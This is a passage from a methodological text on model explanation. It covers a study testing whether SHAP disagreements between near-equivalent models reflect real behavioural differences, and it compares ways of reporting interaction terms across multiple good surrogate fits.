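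However, explanations of two models can differ even when the models behave similarly. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, they changed each of those features and measured the effect on both models' predictions. Each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This failed in 76% of the disagreements for house prices and 66% for wine. If a coin flip decided each of the two comparisons, at least one would fail 75% of the time, so the disagreements contained little information about how the models behaved. They conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method.

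Their test moves one feature at a time by a fixed amount, so it can miss a difference that depends on interactions. The evidence is also limited, because the top features differed in only about a tenth of comparisons and the surviving models were all boosted or bagged trees. Even so, the test adds to model relativism the condition that a researcher should confirm a difference by intervening on both models before reporting it. Four-run contrasts are already interventions, so they need averaging less than SHAP scores do.

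Both studies concern input features of models for tabular data. Their reasoning also applies to retrained networks, which may really differ from one another. It applies less to surrogate fits of one network, because those fits differ only in how they summarise the same recordings.

### Alternatives to the average

A researcher can also report every near-equivalent fit, only what those fits share, or one fit with inclusion probabilities attached. For the three fits at the start of this section, the reports would be:

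| Report | Content |
|---|---|
| Single best fit | A×B |
| Average | A×B 0.69, A×C 0.49 |
| Whole set | A×B; A×C; both |
| What all fits share | no single pair, but always A×B or A×C |
| One fit with inclusion probabilities | A×B (0.69), with A×C (0.49) as a rival and at least one of them certain |

Reporting the whole set of fits loses no information and works well when there are three. It becomes impossible when many weak interactions allow millions of lists, as in the example with 120 equal pairs, so the researcher has to summarise the set.

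Reporting only the interactions that all good fits share gives results that depend heavily on the tolerance, even though it looks like the cautious option. In the earlier example with 10 real pairs, the report would contain all ten at a tolerance of 0.1%. At 0.3% it would be empty, because each pair is missing from one of the 11 acceptable lists. Yet the inclusion probabilities of all ten would be close to 1, because each estimate is about six standard errors from zero.

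Reporting one fit with inclusion probabilities is therefore the better default for a single network. It gives the reader a definite formula to test and shows which of its terms the data support and which have plausible alternatives. The researcher should calculate the probabilities with a learned share of interactions, give a joint probability for terms that can replace one another, and state the set of fits and the priors. Where the probabilities are intermediate and runs take little compute, it is better to record more on/off patterns than to refine the weights.

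For retrained networks, the distribution of each contrast is more informative than a single fit or the mean. Twenty networks with contrasts between −0.25 and −0.15 logits can have the same mean as twenty in which some contrasts are −0.4 and the rest are 0, but a researcher can expect the interaction in the next network only in the first case.
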